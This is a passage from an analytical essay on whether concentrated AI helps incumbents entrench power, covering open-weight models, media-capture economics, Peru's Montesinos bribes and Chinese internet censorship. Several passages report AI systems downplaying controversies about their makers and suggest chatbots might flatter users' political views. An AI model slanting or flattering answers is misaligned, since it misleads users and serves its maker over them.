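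Data and skilled people are harder to share. Models trained only on public collections of web pages rarely match those trained on curated private ones. Most of the people who know how to train a leading model work for a few labs.

Whittaker, who is president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, returned to the argument two years later in *Reframing Impact* (Whittaker, 2026). Whittaker accuses the industry of "narrative arbitrage", meaning that AI companies borrow the good name of open-source software, which arguably did spread power, for a technology that still needs huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure. Whittaker doesn't dismiss open models, though. Signal uses a small one to find faces in photographs, so that people can blur them before posting pictures of a crowd and keep them out of face-recognition databases. The model runs on the phone and sends nothing to a server.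 This modest use protects protesters from surveillance more directly than most of what supporters of open weights propose.

### What the strong open releases changed

When the *Nature* paper came out, Meta's Llama was the best-known family of open models, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had not yet released R1, the model that made open models serious rivals to closed ones. The dependencies have shifted since then, some much more than others.

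Nvidia's hold on AI chips has weakened in China. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese companies have begun to run strong open-weight models on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, and some have started to train on domestic chips. Hugging Face links this to American export controls, which gave Chinese firms a reason to find substitutes. A second supply chain makes the industry less dependent on one company without making users in China less dependent on their government.

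Hosting has opened up the most, now that so many companies rent out open models. But the strongest open models have kept growing. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.4 terabytes, about 75 times the memory of a good laptop.

The software around the models has improved less. In a 2026 developer survey, Mozilla found that open models are put to real use in finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and it attributes the gap to tooling, not capability. Developers who had given up on open models were about as likely as those still using them to complain of cost and legal compliance, but more likely to report trouble running the models.

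Funding is also a weak point, since open models account for a far smaller share of spending than of use. New open models therefore depend on companies or governments that have a reason other than revenue to pay for them and give them away.

Downloadable weights do not show outsiders how a developer made a model. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) quotes James Landay, director of the university's institute for human-centred AI, as calling published weights "open distribution". If that is all openness means, Landay argues, the world has exchanged one set of closed labs for another: "Same concentration of power, different flag." CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* similarly argues that uncritical use of Chinese open-weight models in Europe would replace one dependency with another.

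Some of these dependencies matter more for entrenchment than others. Training a new model takes private data, rare expertise and enormous computing power, but the woman with a complaint about her mayor only needs to run an existing one. The releases of 2025 and 2026 made running a model much easier and training one only somewhat easier. The *Nature* argument therefore still holds for who decides what the next model will output, but it is weaker on whether officials can cut somebody off from the current one.

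The argument is also about companies, and applying it to governments takes another step. Nobel and colleagues supply part of that step. If a few firms control the clouds and the most popular apps, they can decide which political speech or research runs on their platforms, whoever made the model. A government that can pressure those firms also has leverage over users of open models. Scott (2026) notes in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that these companies support openness. Nvidia and the three big cloud providers all signed the July letter, and Scott points out that an institution that stops relying on one model provider may still rely on all four.

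### The photocopier and the broadcast station

Jay Stanley is a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and campaigns for civil rights in the United States. *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025) begins with George Orwell's remark that tanks favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets are democratic. In 2022, Stanley thought ChatGPT looked like a tank. By 2025, there were more developers and smaller models, and Stanley had some hope that language models would turn out closer to muskets.

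Stanley then compares photocopiers with television. Soviet dissidents used photocopiers to pass on forbidden texts, and Daniel Ellsberg used one to leak the Pentagon Papers. A television station suits a despot, since whoever runs it decides what everyone sees. But law and design can offset both tendencies. Independent control, free speech rights, and rules that protect diversity and competition can make broadcasting safe for a democracy, and a manufacturer can build a copier that marks each page so that the police can trace the page to the machine.

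A hosted chatbot resembles a television station in that one company decides what millions of people hear. But chatbot users also talk back, and the company can keep what they say. Besides the protections written for broadcasters, users would therefore need limits on what the company may store and when officials may see it.

Stanley thinks the technology matters as well as the law. In his worst case, a handful of companies control the models everyone uses, and he observes that big companies have historically accommodated authoritarian governments. In *Open vs. Closed*, a later essay in the series, Stanley (2025) says plainly that open models are good for freedom. The ACLU analyst therefore provides the best comparison for the view that institutions matter more, but he doesn't fully hold that view himself.

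### Publicly owned models

If the problem is private control, one remedy is a publicly owned model. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders proposed this early on in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). They asked the US government to fund and direct the development of models that anyone could build on, with technical experts in federal agencies guiding the work. They argued that governments, like big companies, can afford the training. Subsidising startups would not be enough, in their view, because Big Tech companies sell startups computing power and often acquire the startups themselves. Licensing a private model would not give the public control over how the company trained it. Nonprofits can change their mission without asking anyone, as OpenAI did.

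Schneier and Sanders say the government need not own the chip factories or data centres, but Widder, Whittaker and West say much of the industry's power lies there. If that is right, Amazon would still have some power to switch off a public model that runs on its servers.

The larger problem with a public model, at least for entrenchment, is that it belongs to the government of the day. Schneier and Sanders want it to be under political oversight, but admit that the US government does not perfectly protect data or the public interest. They also describe how China has directed nominally private companies to build products that support state surveillance. Public broadcasters face the same danger, and a public model would need at least the protections that have kept some of them independent: charters, separate funding and boards that ministers can't easily dismiss.

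According to Mozilla, a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Publishing all of this might help if a later government distorted the next version, because researchers could compare it with the original and people could keep using their old copies.

### Who can make use of openness

In an October 2026 post for Access Now, Giandana Gigena presents openness as a path to long-term independence. Such independence requires people who can run, alter and replace a model. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a report on how the European Union might build its own capacity, warns that access to open models does not by itself bring the knowledge to do this, or the power to steer or replace the technology one depends on.

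The point is stronger for poorer countries. At a panel during India's AI summit in February 2026, Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, warned that a push to adopt open AI could turn poorer countries into test-beds for other people's models and distract from problems in health and education. Alondra Nelson, a former deputy director of the White House science office, said that openness in software was originally about shifting power and holding people to account, and that the public is now expected to be content with weights. Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026) summarises and transcribes the panel.

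The journalist Karen Hao gave the panel an example of local capacity. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition to help revive the Māori language. It consulted the community first and obtained consent for the recordings. An outside company could have published a far larger model without giving Māori speakers any say in it.

### What the view predicts

If these arguments are right, concentrated AI should do limited political damage in a country with independent courts and a free press. A minister who pressures a provider there risks a lawsuit from the company, a story in the newspapers and a bad result at the next election. Open weights should also do little good where those institutions are missing. The woman with the road contract can write her complaint with a model on her own laptop and leave no record with any company, but if the auditor answers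 to the mayor and no newspaper will print the story, the police can arrest her for sending it.

The second half of the prediction is discouraging because institutional remedies offer the least where people need them most. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose governing AI through checks and balances, but they acknowledge that their proposals assume a liberal democracy, and they leave authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry.

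An incumbent who wants to become entrenched usually tries to weaken institutions. Evidence that AI does little harm in countries with strong courts might therefore mean only that nobody there has yet used it against the courts. A fairer test would follow one provider across several countries. If institutions matter more than who controls the AI, the company should give in to officials more often where judges can't protect it. If it gives in everywhere, concentrated control does harm independently of institutions.

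### The replies

Supporters of open weights can use Stanley's own example against the prediction. Soviet dissidents found the photocopier useful because they had no independent courts or free press. A copy of a model also keeps working after a government has replaced the judges, so it offers some protection when institutions fail. The *Journal of Democracy* went too far when it introduced Gladstein's essay, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, by calling such models "the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism". The weaker claim that they help some people whom no court will help is harder to dismiss.

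Stanley adds that outsiders can sometimes undo censorship in an open model. DeepSeek's R1 avoided topics that the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the search company Perplexity released a fine-tuned version meant to remove the censorship. It is unclear how thoroughly this works, especially if a developer left the material out of the original training data. Nobody outside the company can try this with a closed model.

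The gatekeepers' best reply is that courts and regulators need somebody to give orders to. Nobel and colleagues argue that releasing weights empowers individual users but weakens society's power to set and enforce rules, because no one can bring thousands of anonymous copies into compliance and it is hard to find a single party to hold responsible. On this account, institutions can't matter more than who holds the weights, because who holds them determines what institutions can enforce.

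This argument is strong when applied to fraudsters. It is weaker when the abuser is a government, because a court can find an interior ministry and order it to stop, whether or not a company hosts its model. But the court first has to learn of the abuse. A ministry that uses a hosted model leaves records with a provider, and the provider's staff might object or a judge might question the provider, whereas a ministry that runs its own copy holds the only records.

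## Are many AI providers harder to capture than one?

Economists have studied whether many newspapers and television channels are harder for a government to control than a few. Their work suggests that, for AI companies, the answer depends on what the government wants from them.

### What silence costs

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), by the economists Besley and Prat. In the model, voters can't yet tell whether the incumbent is good or bad. If the incumbent is bad, reporters may find proof, and if they do, every outlet has it. The incumbent learns what the outlets have and privately offers each one a payment to drop the story. The outlets all decide at once, and then people vote. Voters choose the challenger if they have seen proof and keep the incumbent if none comes out. Outlets can suppress news but can't invent it, and a single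 outlet that publishes is enough to inform every voter.

A story brings in a total extra income of *a* from readers or viewers, which the outlets that run it share equally. An incumbent must spend τ (tau) to give an owner one unit of benefit. This amount is high where prosecutors and legal limits make favours hard to hide, and low where the state owns the outlet or the owner has other businesses that a minister can help.

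Suppose two local papers have the documents on the mayor who steered a road contract to a relative. A paper that prints the story alone earns *a* = 10 (in thousands of dollars), and if both print it, each earns 5. Silencing only one paper is useless to the mayor, so he makes offers only when he expects both editors to accept. An editor who knows this also knows that refusing would let her paper print the story alone and earn 10, so each paper has to receive 10. With τ = 2, that costs the mayor 20 per paper, or 40 in total. If staying unexposed is worth 50 to him, he pays. A third paper would raise the total to 60, so he would pay nobody and all three would print the story.

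In general, silencing *n* outlets costs *n* × τ × *a*, and the incumbent captures the press if this cost is less than *r*, the value of staying in office. In the mayor's case, the limit is 50/20 = 2.5, so the mayor would capture two papers but not three.

Capturing the press entrenches the incumbent, because the challenger then has no chance of winning. With a free press, the challenger's chance is the probability that the incumbent is bad multiplied by the probability that reporters find proof. If half of all politicians are bad and reporters find proof three times in four, the challenger's chance is 37.5%.

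Besley and Prat checked the idea against data from 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers held more than 75% of the market, the president or prime minister had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere, and corruption was worse. They warn against reading these figures as cause and effect. One reason, given in Prat and Strömberg's survey of the field, *The Political Economy of Mass Media* (2011), is that politicians who have more to steal also have more reason to silence the press.

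Some historical evidence supports the part of the model about income. Prat and Strömberg cite research showing that 13% of American daily newspapers claimed to be independent in 1870 and 47% did by 1900, after a growing market had made news profitable without money from political parties.

### The secret police chief's price list

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service and in practice much of the state under President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s, kept unusually good records of his bribes. He made people sign receipts, drew up contracts and filmed himself handing over cash, partly so that he could ruin anyone who turned on him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

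| | Whom he needed | Typical monthly payment | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Every widely watched channel | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the three largest | More than $3 million |
| Politicians | Enough for a majority in Congress | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | Enough to win each case | $5,000 to $10,000 in the senior courts | About $250,000 (a rough estimate) |

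Montesinos typically paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as a politician. Owners were richer, which explains part of the difference, but McMillan and Zoido doubt that it explains all of it, because the channels were deep in debt. They also point to the owners' bargaining power. Fujimori's party was ten seats short of a majority, and Montesinos bought seventeen of the 69 opposition members, twelve to change parties and five to inform. If any of them had refused, he would have asked another. On the Supreme Court, he needed only three of the five judges. But a single popular channel could expose him however many others he had bought, so each owner could hold out for a high price. Besley and Prat's model follows the same logic.

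Under a contract worth $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and agreed to show nothing about candidates without his written approval.

The one channel Montesinos did not buy was Channel N, a cable service with only tens of thousands of subscribers. In September 2000, opposition politicians released a video of him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The other channels then stopped siding with the government, and it collapsed.

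One free outlet may not be enough. Channel N had been free all along, and when it broadcast an opposition candidate's press conference that every other channel ignored, Montesinos boasted that the event had never existed. The evidence was stronger in 2000, because nobody could explain away a film of a bribe. Growth had also slowed, and the election that May had been so blatantly rigged that people were already protesting. In the same year, Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, stayed in power despite recordings that were arguably worse.

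Peru also departs from Besley and Prat's model, in which the incumbent buys every outlet or none. Montesinos left several newspapers alone for years because, as he said on tape, he worried about a channel that reached two million people, not a print run of 80,000.

### When more outlets make capture cheaper

*The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) models that kind of partial capture. Some voters look for political news and find it wherever it appears. The rest read one outlet for sport or gossip, and learn of a scandal only if that outlet carries it. A politician who needs half the votes can therefore leave a few outlets free.

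Suppose that 40% of voters look for political news, that an outlet's profit rises with the square of its readership, and that staying in office is worth 1. By Trombetta and Rossignoli's formula, buying enough silence costs 0.64 with one outlet, 0.96 with three and 1.28 with five. With four or five outlets, silence costs more than office is worth, so the press is free. With six, the cost drops to 0.40, because the politician can now let one outlet publish. Only the 40% and a sixth of the other voters will see the story, which is exactly half of all voters, and the incumbent wins ties in the model. The other five outlets also become cheaper to bribe, since any that published the story would have to share the interested readers with the free outlet.

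The result depends on most voters not looking for political news and on profits growing faster than readership. It is a theory, and the evidence for it is mainly anecdotal, such as Bulgaria's loss-making newspapers, which depend on government advertising. Trombetta and Rossignoli do cite one study in which incumbents were more likely to win re-election after new newspapers appeared. That is the opposite of what Besley and Prat would predict, though voters may simply have liked what they read.

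### Needing every provider, or only one

These studies cover newspapers and television, so applying them to AI is an inference. The most useful point to carry over is that Montesinos needed every popular channel but only a few congressmen.

A government that wants to censor chatbots faces the same problem he had with the channels. If it gets one provider's chatbot to stop discussing the road contract, people can ask another, and chatbots already differ in what they refuse. Closing a journalist's account also achieves little if a rival provider opens one for her. More providers should make it harder to censor chatbots and to cut off users.

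How many providers a censor must reach depends on which ones people use. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate of use across six chatbots in September. A few months earlier, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported a much lower share by a different measure, with Google's Gemini gaining. Even on the lower figure, whoever controlled ChatGPT's answers would reach a large part of the public, much as Montesinos did through Channel 4. The existence of five rivals therefore matters less than how many people would bother to switch to them.

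The commercial reward for speaking out may also be much smaller for a chatbot than for a newspaper. Scandals sell newspapers, but most people probably choose a chatbot for help with homework, code or email, and few would switch providers over one evasive answer about a minister. If *a* falls from 10 to 1 in the mayor's example, silencing three providers costs 6 instead of 60, and silencing them all would become too expensive for the mayor only if there were at least twenty-five.

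A government that wants to analyse its own bulk data needs only one capable and willing supplier. Like Montesinos with Congress, it can pass over the rest, so every additional provider improves its chances of finding one.

Adding providers makes censorship harder but surveillance easier, because censorship requires every provider to comply, while surveillance requires only one. Suppose providers decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of refusing a surveillance contract. The chance that at least one accepts is 10% with a single provider and 65% with ten. If each has a 90% chance of giving in to a demand for censorship, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three providers and 35% with ten.

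Providers don't decide independently. A manager who expects a competitor to take the contract has less reason to turn it down, since refusing would lose the money without preventing the surveillance. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how this works from the buyer's side. With only one capable supplier, a government has no leverage over it, but with several, it can exclude one and lose little, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic and signed with others.

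Having many AI providers makes it harder for a government to collect people's conversations in bulk, but it gives a known target little protection. Officials can read one dissident's chats by getting access to the provider she uses, however many others exist. Mass collection requires access to providers that together serve most of the market.

Publishing weights takes both effects to their limit, because citizens and ministries can then both do without a provider.

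### Threats are cheaper than bribes

All of this assumes that the government pays for obedience. Many governments threaten instead, and Prat and Strömberg show how threats fit the same formula. A government that can prosecute or kill journalists can offer them their freedom or their lives, which they value greatly, while giving up almost nothing. That makes τ very small. If τ is 0.1 instead of 2 in the mayor's example, silencing a paper costs 1 and it takes fifty papers to keep the press free. In *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"), Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) model politics in which pressure groups use bribes and punishment together.

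However, threatening a media owner can provoke a backlash. Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Peru's Channel 2, turned down a $19 million bribe, by his own account, and his channel then broadcast reports of torture by the intelligence service. The government stripped him of his citizenship, which barred him from owning a channel, and a friendly judge handed control to minority shareholders. That silenced Channel 2, but it brought protests in Lima, a condemnation from the US House of Representatives and a hearing at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. McMillan and Zoido take this as a sign that the remaining owners had some bargaining power. Montesinos took over a television channel this way only once.

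A public attack on one owner is costly partly because everyone can see who the target is. A rule that applies to every AI company looks more like ordinary regulation, and the cost of imposing it hardly rises with the number of companies. The formula *n* × τ × *a* has no term for a cost that stays fixed as *n* grows.

Besley and Prat also consider a government that rewards papers for keeping quiet with access, such as an exclusive interview, instead of cash. Interviews cost the government nothing, but having many papers still helps, because an interview shared among thirty papers is worth little to each. A permit to release a model or export a chip, however, is worth roughly as much to a company when its competitors have one too. If officials can withhold such permits at their discretion, having more companies gives little protection against capture. Amodei's proposed power to block unsafe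 models is of this kind.

*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends competition as a complement to regulation. It argues that concentrated media power makes it practical for authorities to go after particular platforms, and that rules about what models may say can leave companies more open to official pressure. The case for competition is fair when the pressure is informal, because officials have to contact each company and follow up. It is weaker against a licensing rule, which can apply to every company at once.

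### Which providers count as separate

The model's formula uses the number of independent outlets, but ten AI providers may all depend on the same three clouds and one chip designer. A government that wanted to shut off an uncooperative provider could go to its cloud company, so for that purpose the formula should use the number of clouds. This dependence matters less if the government wants to change an AI's answers, because a cloud company would have trouble altering them without the provider noticing.

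Ownership also affects how easily a government can capture a company. Until 2003, the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and its car business stood to gain from import limits and subsidies for new cars. Besley and Prat use this example to show how a government can reward a paper without paying it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon likewise have large businesses outside AI that officials can help or hurt. By this reasoning, a company that sells only a chatbot should be harder to influence, unless its largest customer is the government. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (2026) describes a "tech-oligarchic" form of capture now taking shape in the United States, and another in Israel that depends on billionaire patrons.

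Besley and Prat also expect foreign owners to be more independent, because they owe less to the local government. This is an argument for giving American users access to Chinese models as well as American ones. Washington can pressure OpenAI but can't easily pressure Moonshot, and the reverse is true of Beijing.

### Slant that nobody sees

The biggest difference between chatbots and newspapers may be that chatbot users can't see what they are missing. In Besley and Prat's model, silencing outlets is expensive because people flock to the one that prints the story. Newspaper readers can compare front pages at a news-stand and see which ones carry the scandal, but each chatbot user sees only a private answer. If users don't notice the slant, the provider that answers fully wins no extra customers, *a* is close to zero, and a government could silence any number of providers cheaply.

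*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. Political slant could work the same way, but the finding doesn't show whether users recognize the commercial slant.

Chatbots can also produce false stories, whereas Besley and Prat assume that media outlets can only hide true ones. Besley and Prat acknowledge that competition may make slant worse when it comes from what readers want to hear. A chatbot company trying to keep its users might make more money by flattering their political views than by correcting them.

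However, chatbots are not yet the only place to learn about a road contract, so a government that captured all of them would still have to deal with the newspapers. Users also wouldn't all need to watch for slant themselves if researchers or journalists regularly put the same political questions to every major chatbot and published the differences. They could then compare answers the way readers compare headlines, and a provider that refused to stay silent would stand to benefit.

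## What governments did with control of the internet

Governments learned to control the internet through the cables, masts and service providers inside their countries. In the internet's early years, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, Western democracies believed that it would give people everywhere free access to information and spread democratic principles. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) cites research that partly supports this belief, showing that high-speed internet helped end a Malaysian coalition's 40-year hold on power and that social media helped Russians organise protests.

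### Blocking at the border, liability at home

When someone types in a web address, their phone first looks up the site's numerical address through a directory service. China's Great Firewall, a filtering system that the Ministry of Public Security has operated since 2003, inspects traffic that crosses the border. If a phone looks up a banned site, the firewall can send back a false address, so the page never loads. Researchers can detect this by sending a lookup request to an address where no computer exists, because any reply must come from the censor (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026, *Geedge Cases*).

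The Chinese government needs the firewall because it has no jurisdiction over foreign publishers. During the experiment in Chen and Yang's *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the firewall blocked 12 of the world's 100 most visited websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook. It also blocked nine of the top 20 news sites.

Inside China, the state can leave much of the censorship to companies because the law holds platforms responsible for what their users post. Newspapers and news sites censor themselves or follow orders from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, while social networks such as Weibo and WeChat filter keywords and delete posts. The Harvard political scientist Gary King estimated that about 200,000 people censored posts by hand, some in government and some inside the social media firms (King (2014), in *Reverse Engineering Chinese Censorship*).

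Users have always been able to get around the barrier, for example with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic in encrypted form to a server abroad that fetches the blocked page. When Chen and Yang began their experiment in 2015, some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly regulated their use. Yet only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly paid for one. The authorities could have disrupted VPNs much more. They cut off some of the cheaper ones during the annual meeting of the National People's Congress and left most alone for the rest of the year, presumably because businesses needed them.

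Margaret Roberts, a political scientist, calls this method friction in the book *Censored* (2018). A little extra time, money or effort is enough to put off people who are only mildly curious. Roberts argues that the government concentrates on the gatekeepers of information, so ordinary users run into few explicit prohibitions. Friction works less well when people notice it. After the firewall suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got a VPN to regain access, and some went on to visit other blocked sites for the first time.

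### What the censors delete

Chinese censors also leave up more than outsiders had assumed. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected more than 11 million social media posts soon after publication and later checked which ones had disappeared. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies often stayed online. Censors tended to remove posts that could bring people together outside the state's control, whether the posts supported the government or opposed it.

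Their method missed posts that a filter stopped before they appeared. For a second study, *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts wrote their own posts. Assistants in China and the United States opened 200 accounts on 100 sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts. The type of post each account sent was chosen at random, so differences in deletion could be attributed to the content rather than the writer. Posts about collective action were again much more likely to disappear. The team also set up its own social media site and bought the censoring technology from Chinese firms, as any new platform would.

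If the censors were consistent, the woman with the road contract could have denounced her mayor online in China in 2013, but they would probably have deleted a post asking her neighbours to meet outside the town hall. Her complaint might even have been useful to Beijing. Some scholars cited in Chen and Yang's paper argue that the central government lets limited criticism circulate so that it can find out about discontent and deal with it. She would have had more trouble getting her complaint into a newspaper, since government corruption was among the topics that Chinese media censored most heavily in 2016. Both of King's studies are more than a decade old, and the censors' priorities may have changed.

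### Free access for students in Beijing

If the barrier mostly just makes blocked sites inconvenient to reach, removing it should show how much people want to use them. In late 2015 Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used circumvention tools. They randomly chose two-thirds of the rest to receive a free 18-month subscription to one of the best such tools on the market, which logged the time they spent on each foreign site.

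The economists also encouraged some of the students, again chosen at random, to read foreign news. For two months they sent these students newsletters about blocked news sites. For another two months they gave them four quizzes, each worth $2.50, with answers on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition.

Access alone changed very little. Only 55% of the students who received just the tool activated it, while 86% activated a free video-streaming account that the economists gave out the same way. Active users spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, more than half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter and almost none on foreign news.

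The newsletters made no difference either, so the main obstacle can't have been that students didn't know such sites existed. The quizzes did increase reading. While they ran, students who had activated the tool read the *New York Times* for 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading it after the payments stopped. Over the following year, the encouraged group read it for 3.4 minutes a week more than the others, counting those who never switched the tool on. For comparison, the paper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged about 13 minutes a week. When the free subscriptions to the tool ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew. Nearly 21% of those who had received only the tool also planned to keep it, so part of the appeal was probably Google and social media.

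Reading the news changed the students' opinions. The encouraged group knew more about censored events, expected slower economic growth, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but they were no more likely to protest. Following foreign news about an event also made a student's roommate 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

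Chen and Yang used these rates in a simple model of the student population. In the model, giving many more students free access leaves most of them uninformed, because too few read anything and information spreads slowly between roommates. Giving everyone both free access and encouragement informs the whole student body. On this account, censorship is robust only as long as people don't want the information it hides, and growing up with a censored internet helps keep them from wanting it.

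The students were an elite group, and about a quarter of them dropped out before the last survey, though at similar rates whether or not they had received the tool. The economists also couldn't see what anyone read on Facebook or Twitter, so the students may have seen some political content there. Two findings make fear a less convincing explanation. Students knew that the tool kept logs, and most still used it to visit pornographic sites. They also admitted to distrusting the central government about as often when asked directly (68.9%) as in a format that hid individual answers (69.7%).

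### Mobile internet and trust in government

Elsewhere, access changed people's opinions without anyone paying them to read. Guriev and colleagues studied the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks that let people browse freely and watch videos on a phone. They combined coverage maps with Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Gallup asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread.

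The economists compared changes in confidence rather than levels, because places with and without 3G differ in wealth and much else. Suppose confidence falls from 52% to 47% in a region that gains 3G, and from 50% to 48% over the same years in a region that doesn't. Confidence in the first region would have fallen two points anyway, as it did in the second, so 3G accounts for the other three. After also adjusting for income, unemployment and other factors, the economists estimate that going from no coverage to full coverage lowers confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. The average region gained 39 points of coverage over the decade, which lowered its confidence by 6.3 × 0.39, or about 2.5 points, from an average of 51%. Across all four questions, the effect was about as large as that of a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

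Phone companies might have happened to expand where governments were already losing support. Several checks make this unlikely:

- Coverage that arrived the following year did not predict this year's opinions. In regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year, approval fell just after the jump and not before it.
- The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but barely any internet, did not lower approval, so people were not reacting to phone masts in general.
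- Lightning damages network equipment and raises the cost of running it, which slowed the spread of 3G in stormy regions, mostly in poorer countries. Lightning has no obvious reason to change people's views of their government by any other route. When the economists used only the differences in coverage that lightning predicts, approval still fell.

In the poorer countries, the lightning estimate was about two and a half times as large as the ordinary one. Taken literally, it would mean that 3G persuaded more people than it reached, unless users passed on what they saw to people without a connection. The direction of the effect is in little doubt, but its size is much less certain.

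Approval of the government fell only where the internet was not censored, which is the most important finding for entrenchment. Under heavy censorship, gaining internet access had about zero effect on approval. Approval fell more where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. Governments that censor may also differ from others in ways the study can't fully account for. However, Guriev and colleagues show that one likely source of bias, that unpopular governments are keener to censor, would make the difference look smaller than it is.

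The effect appears to come from news about corruption. After scandals such as the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, perceptions of corruption rose more in regions with 3G. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, approval of the government went up.

In 102 parliamentary elections across 33 European democracies, the arrival of 3G reduced the incumbent party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points in an average region. Populist opposition parties gained votes and other opposition parties did not, while populist governments also lost votes. Some of the information that spread online was false, as in the mass WhatsApp messaging before Brazil's 2018 election. An open internet therefore made incumbents easier to remove without necessarily giving voters better information about whom to replace them with.

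Access may have had so little effect on the Beijing students because they had to look for foreign news, whereas much of what 3G users see on social media appears without their searching for it.

### The firewall as an export

If censorship protects a government's approval, other governments have a reason to want it, and they can now buy it. On September 11, 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences appeared online. Wu (2025) called it the largest leak of internal documents in the Great Firewall's history in *Geedge & MESA Leak*. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall.

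InterSecLab, a research group that analysed the files, found that Geedge had government customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, as well as one it could not identify. Geedge's products inspect the contents of internet traffic, monitor mobile subscribers in real time and let a government set different rules for each region. Geedge has also built provincial systems inside China that are separate from the national firewall, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*.

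Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million website names from the leak and tested them from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 blocked names that were on neither of the two lists researchers most often use to measure censorship. In Pakistan, they found 113,796 blocked sites using the leaked names, compared with 617 using the best-known list of politically sensitive sites. The tests show that these sites were blocked, but not that Geedge's equipment blocked them. They also suggest that outsiders had been seeing only a small part of the censorship.

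The leak also helped opponents of censorship. For *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the Geedge firewall and found traces of its code in China's Great Firewall. The code matched one of the Great Firewall's three known filtering systems, according to *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (Cimpanu, 2026). The researchers found the code patchy and full of bugs, which makers of circumvention tools may be able to exploit.

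### Switching the network off

A government that can't filter the internet precisely can shut it off. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, a record, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95, and India, a democracy, had 65. Russia's 20 are almost certainly a severe undercount, since Access Now is still verifying reports of hundreds or thousands of others. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. Tanzania's authorities shut off the internet for five days during the October 2025 elections, while security forces killed protesters.

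The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 96 shutdowns in 14 countries from January 2025 to early 2026. Access Now also counts the blocking of single platforms, which probably explains part of the gap. Its total is a better measure of how often governments interfere with connections than of how often whole populations go offline.

Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on civil liberties, found that internet freedom fell for the sixteenth year in a row (Vesteinsson 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions worsened in 16 of the 38 countries it assessed and improved in 8. It had paused coverage of 34 others, so the latest decline is based on about half the usual number of countries.

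Iran recorded the steepest fall. The government imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days in January 2026 as it killed thousands of protesters, and another for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February. Shutdowns also hurt a country's elite, and Iran has been trying to limit that harm. By May, telecoms companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages, which offered access to the global internet at five times the normal price to subscribers who agreed to surveillance. Russia drew up a list of approved services, including state media and the state-owned messenger Max, that providers should keep running during a shutdown. Kyrgyzstan's president ordered all international traffic through a single company that the state had just nationalised, leaving one chokepoint where there had been several.

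Control of the internet doesn't guarantee that a government will stay in power. Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh repeatedly cut internet connections, including during the 2024 uprising, but still fell. The country then had its first year without a shutdown since 2016.

### From networks to models

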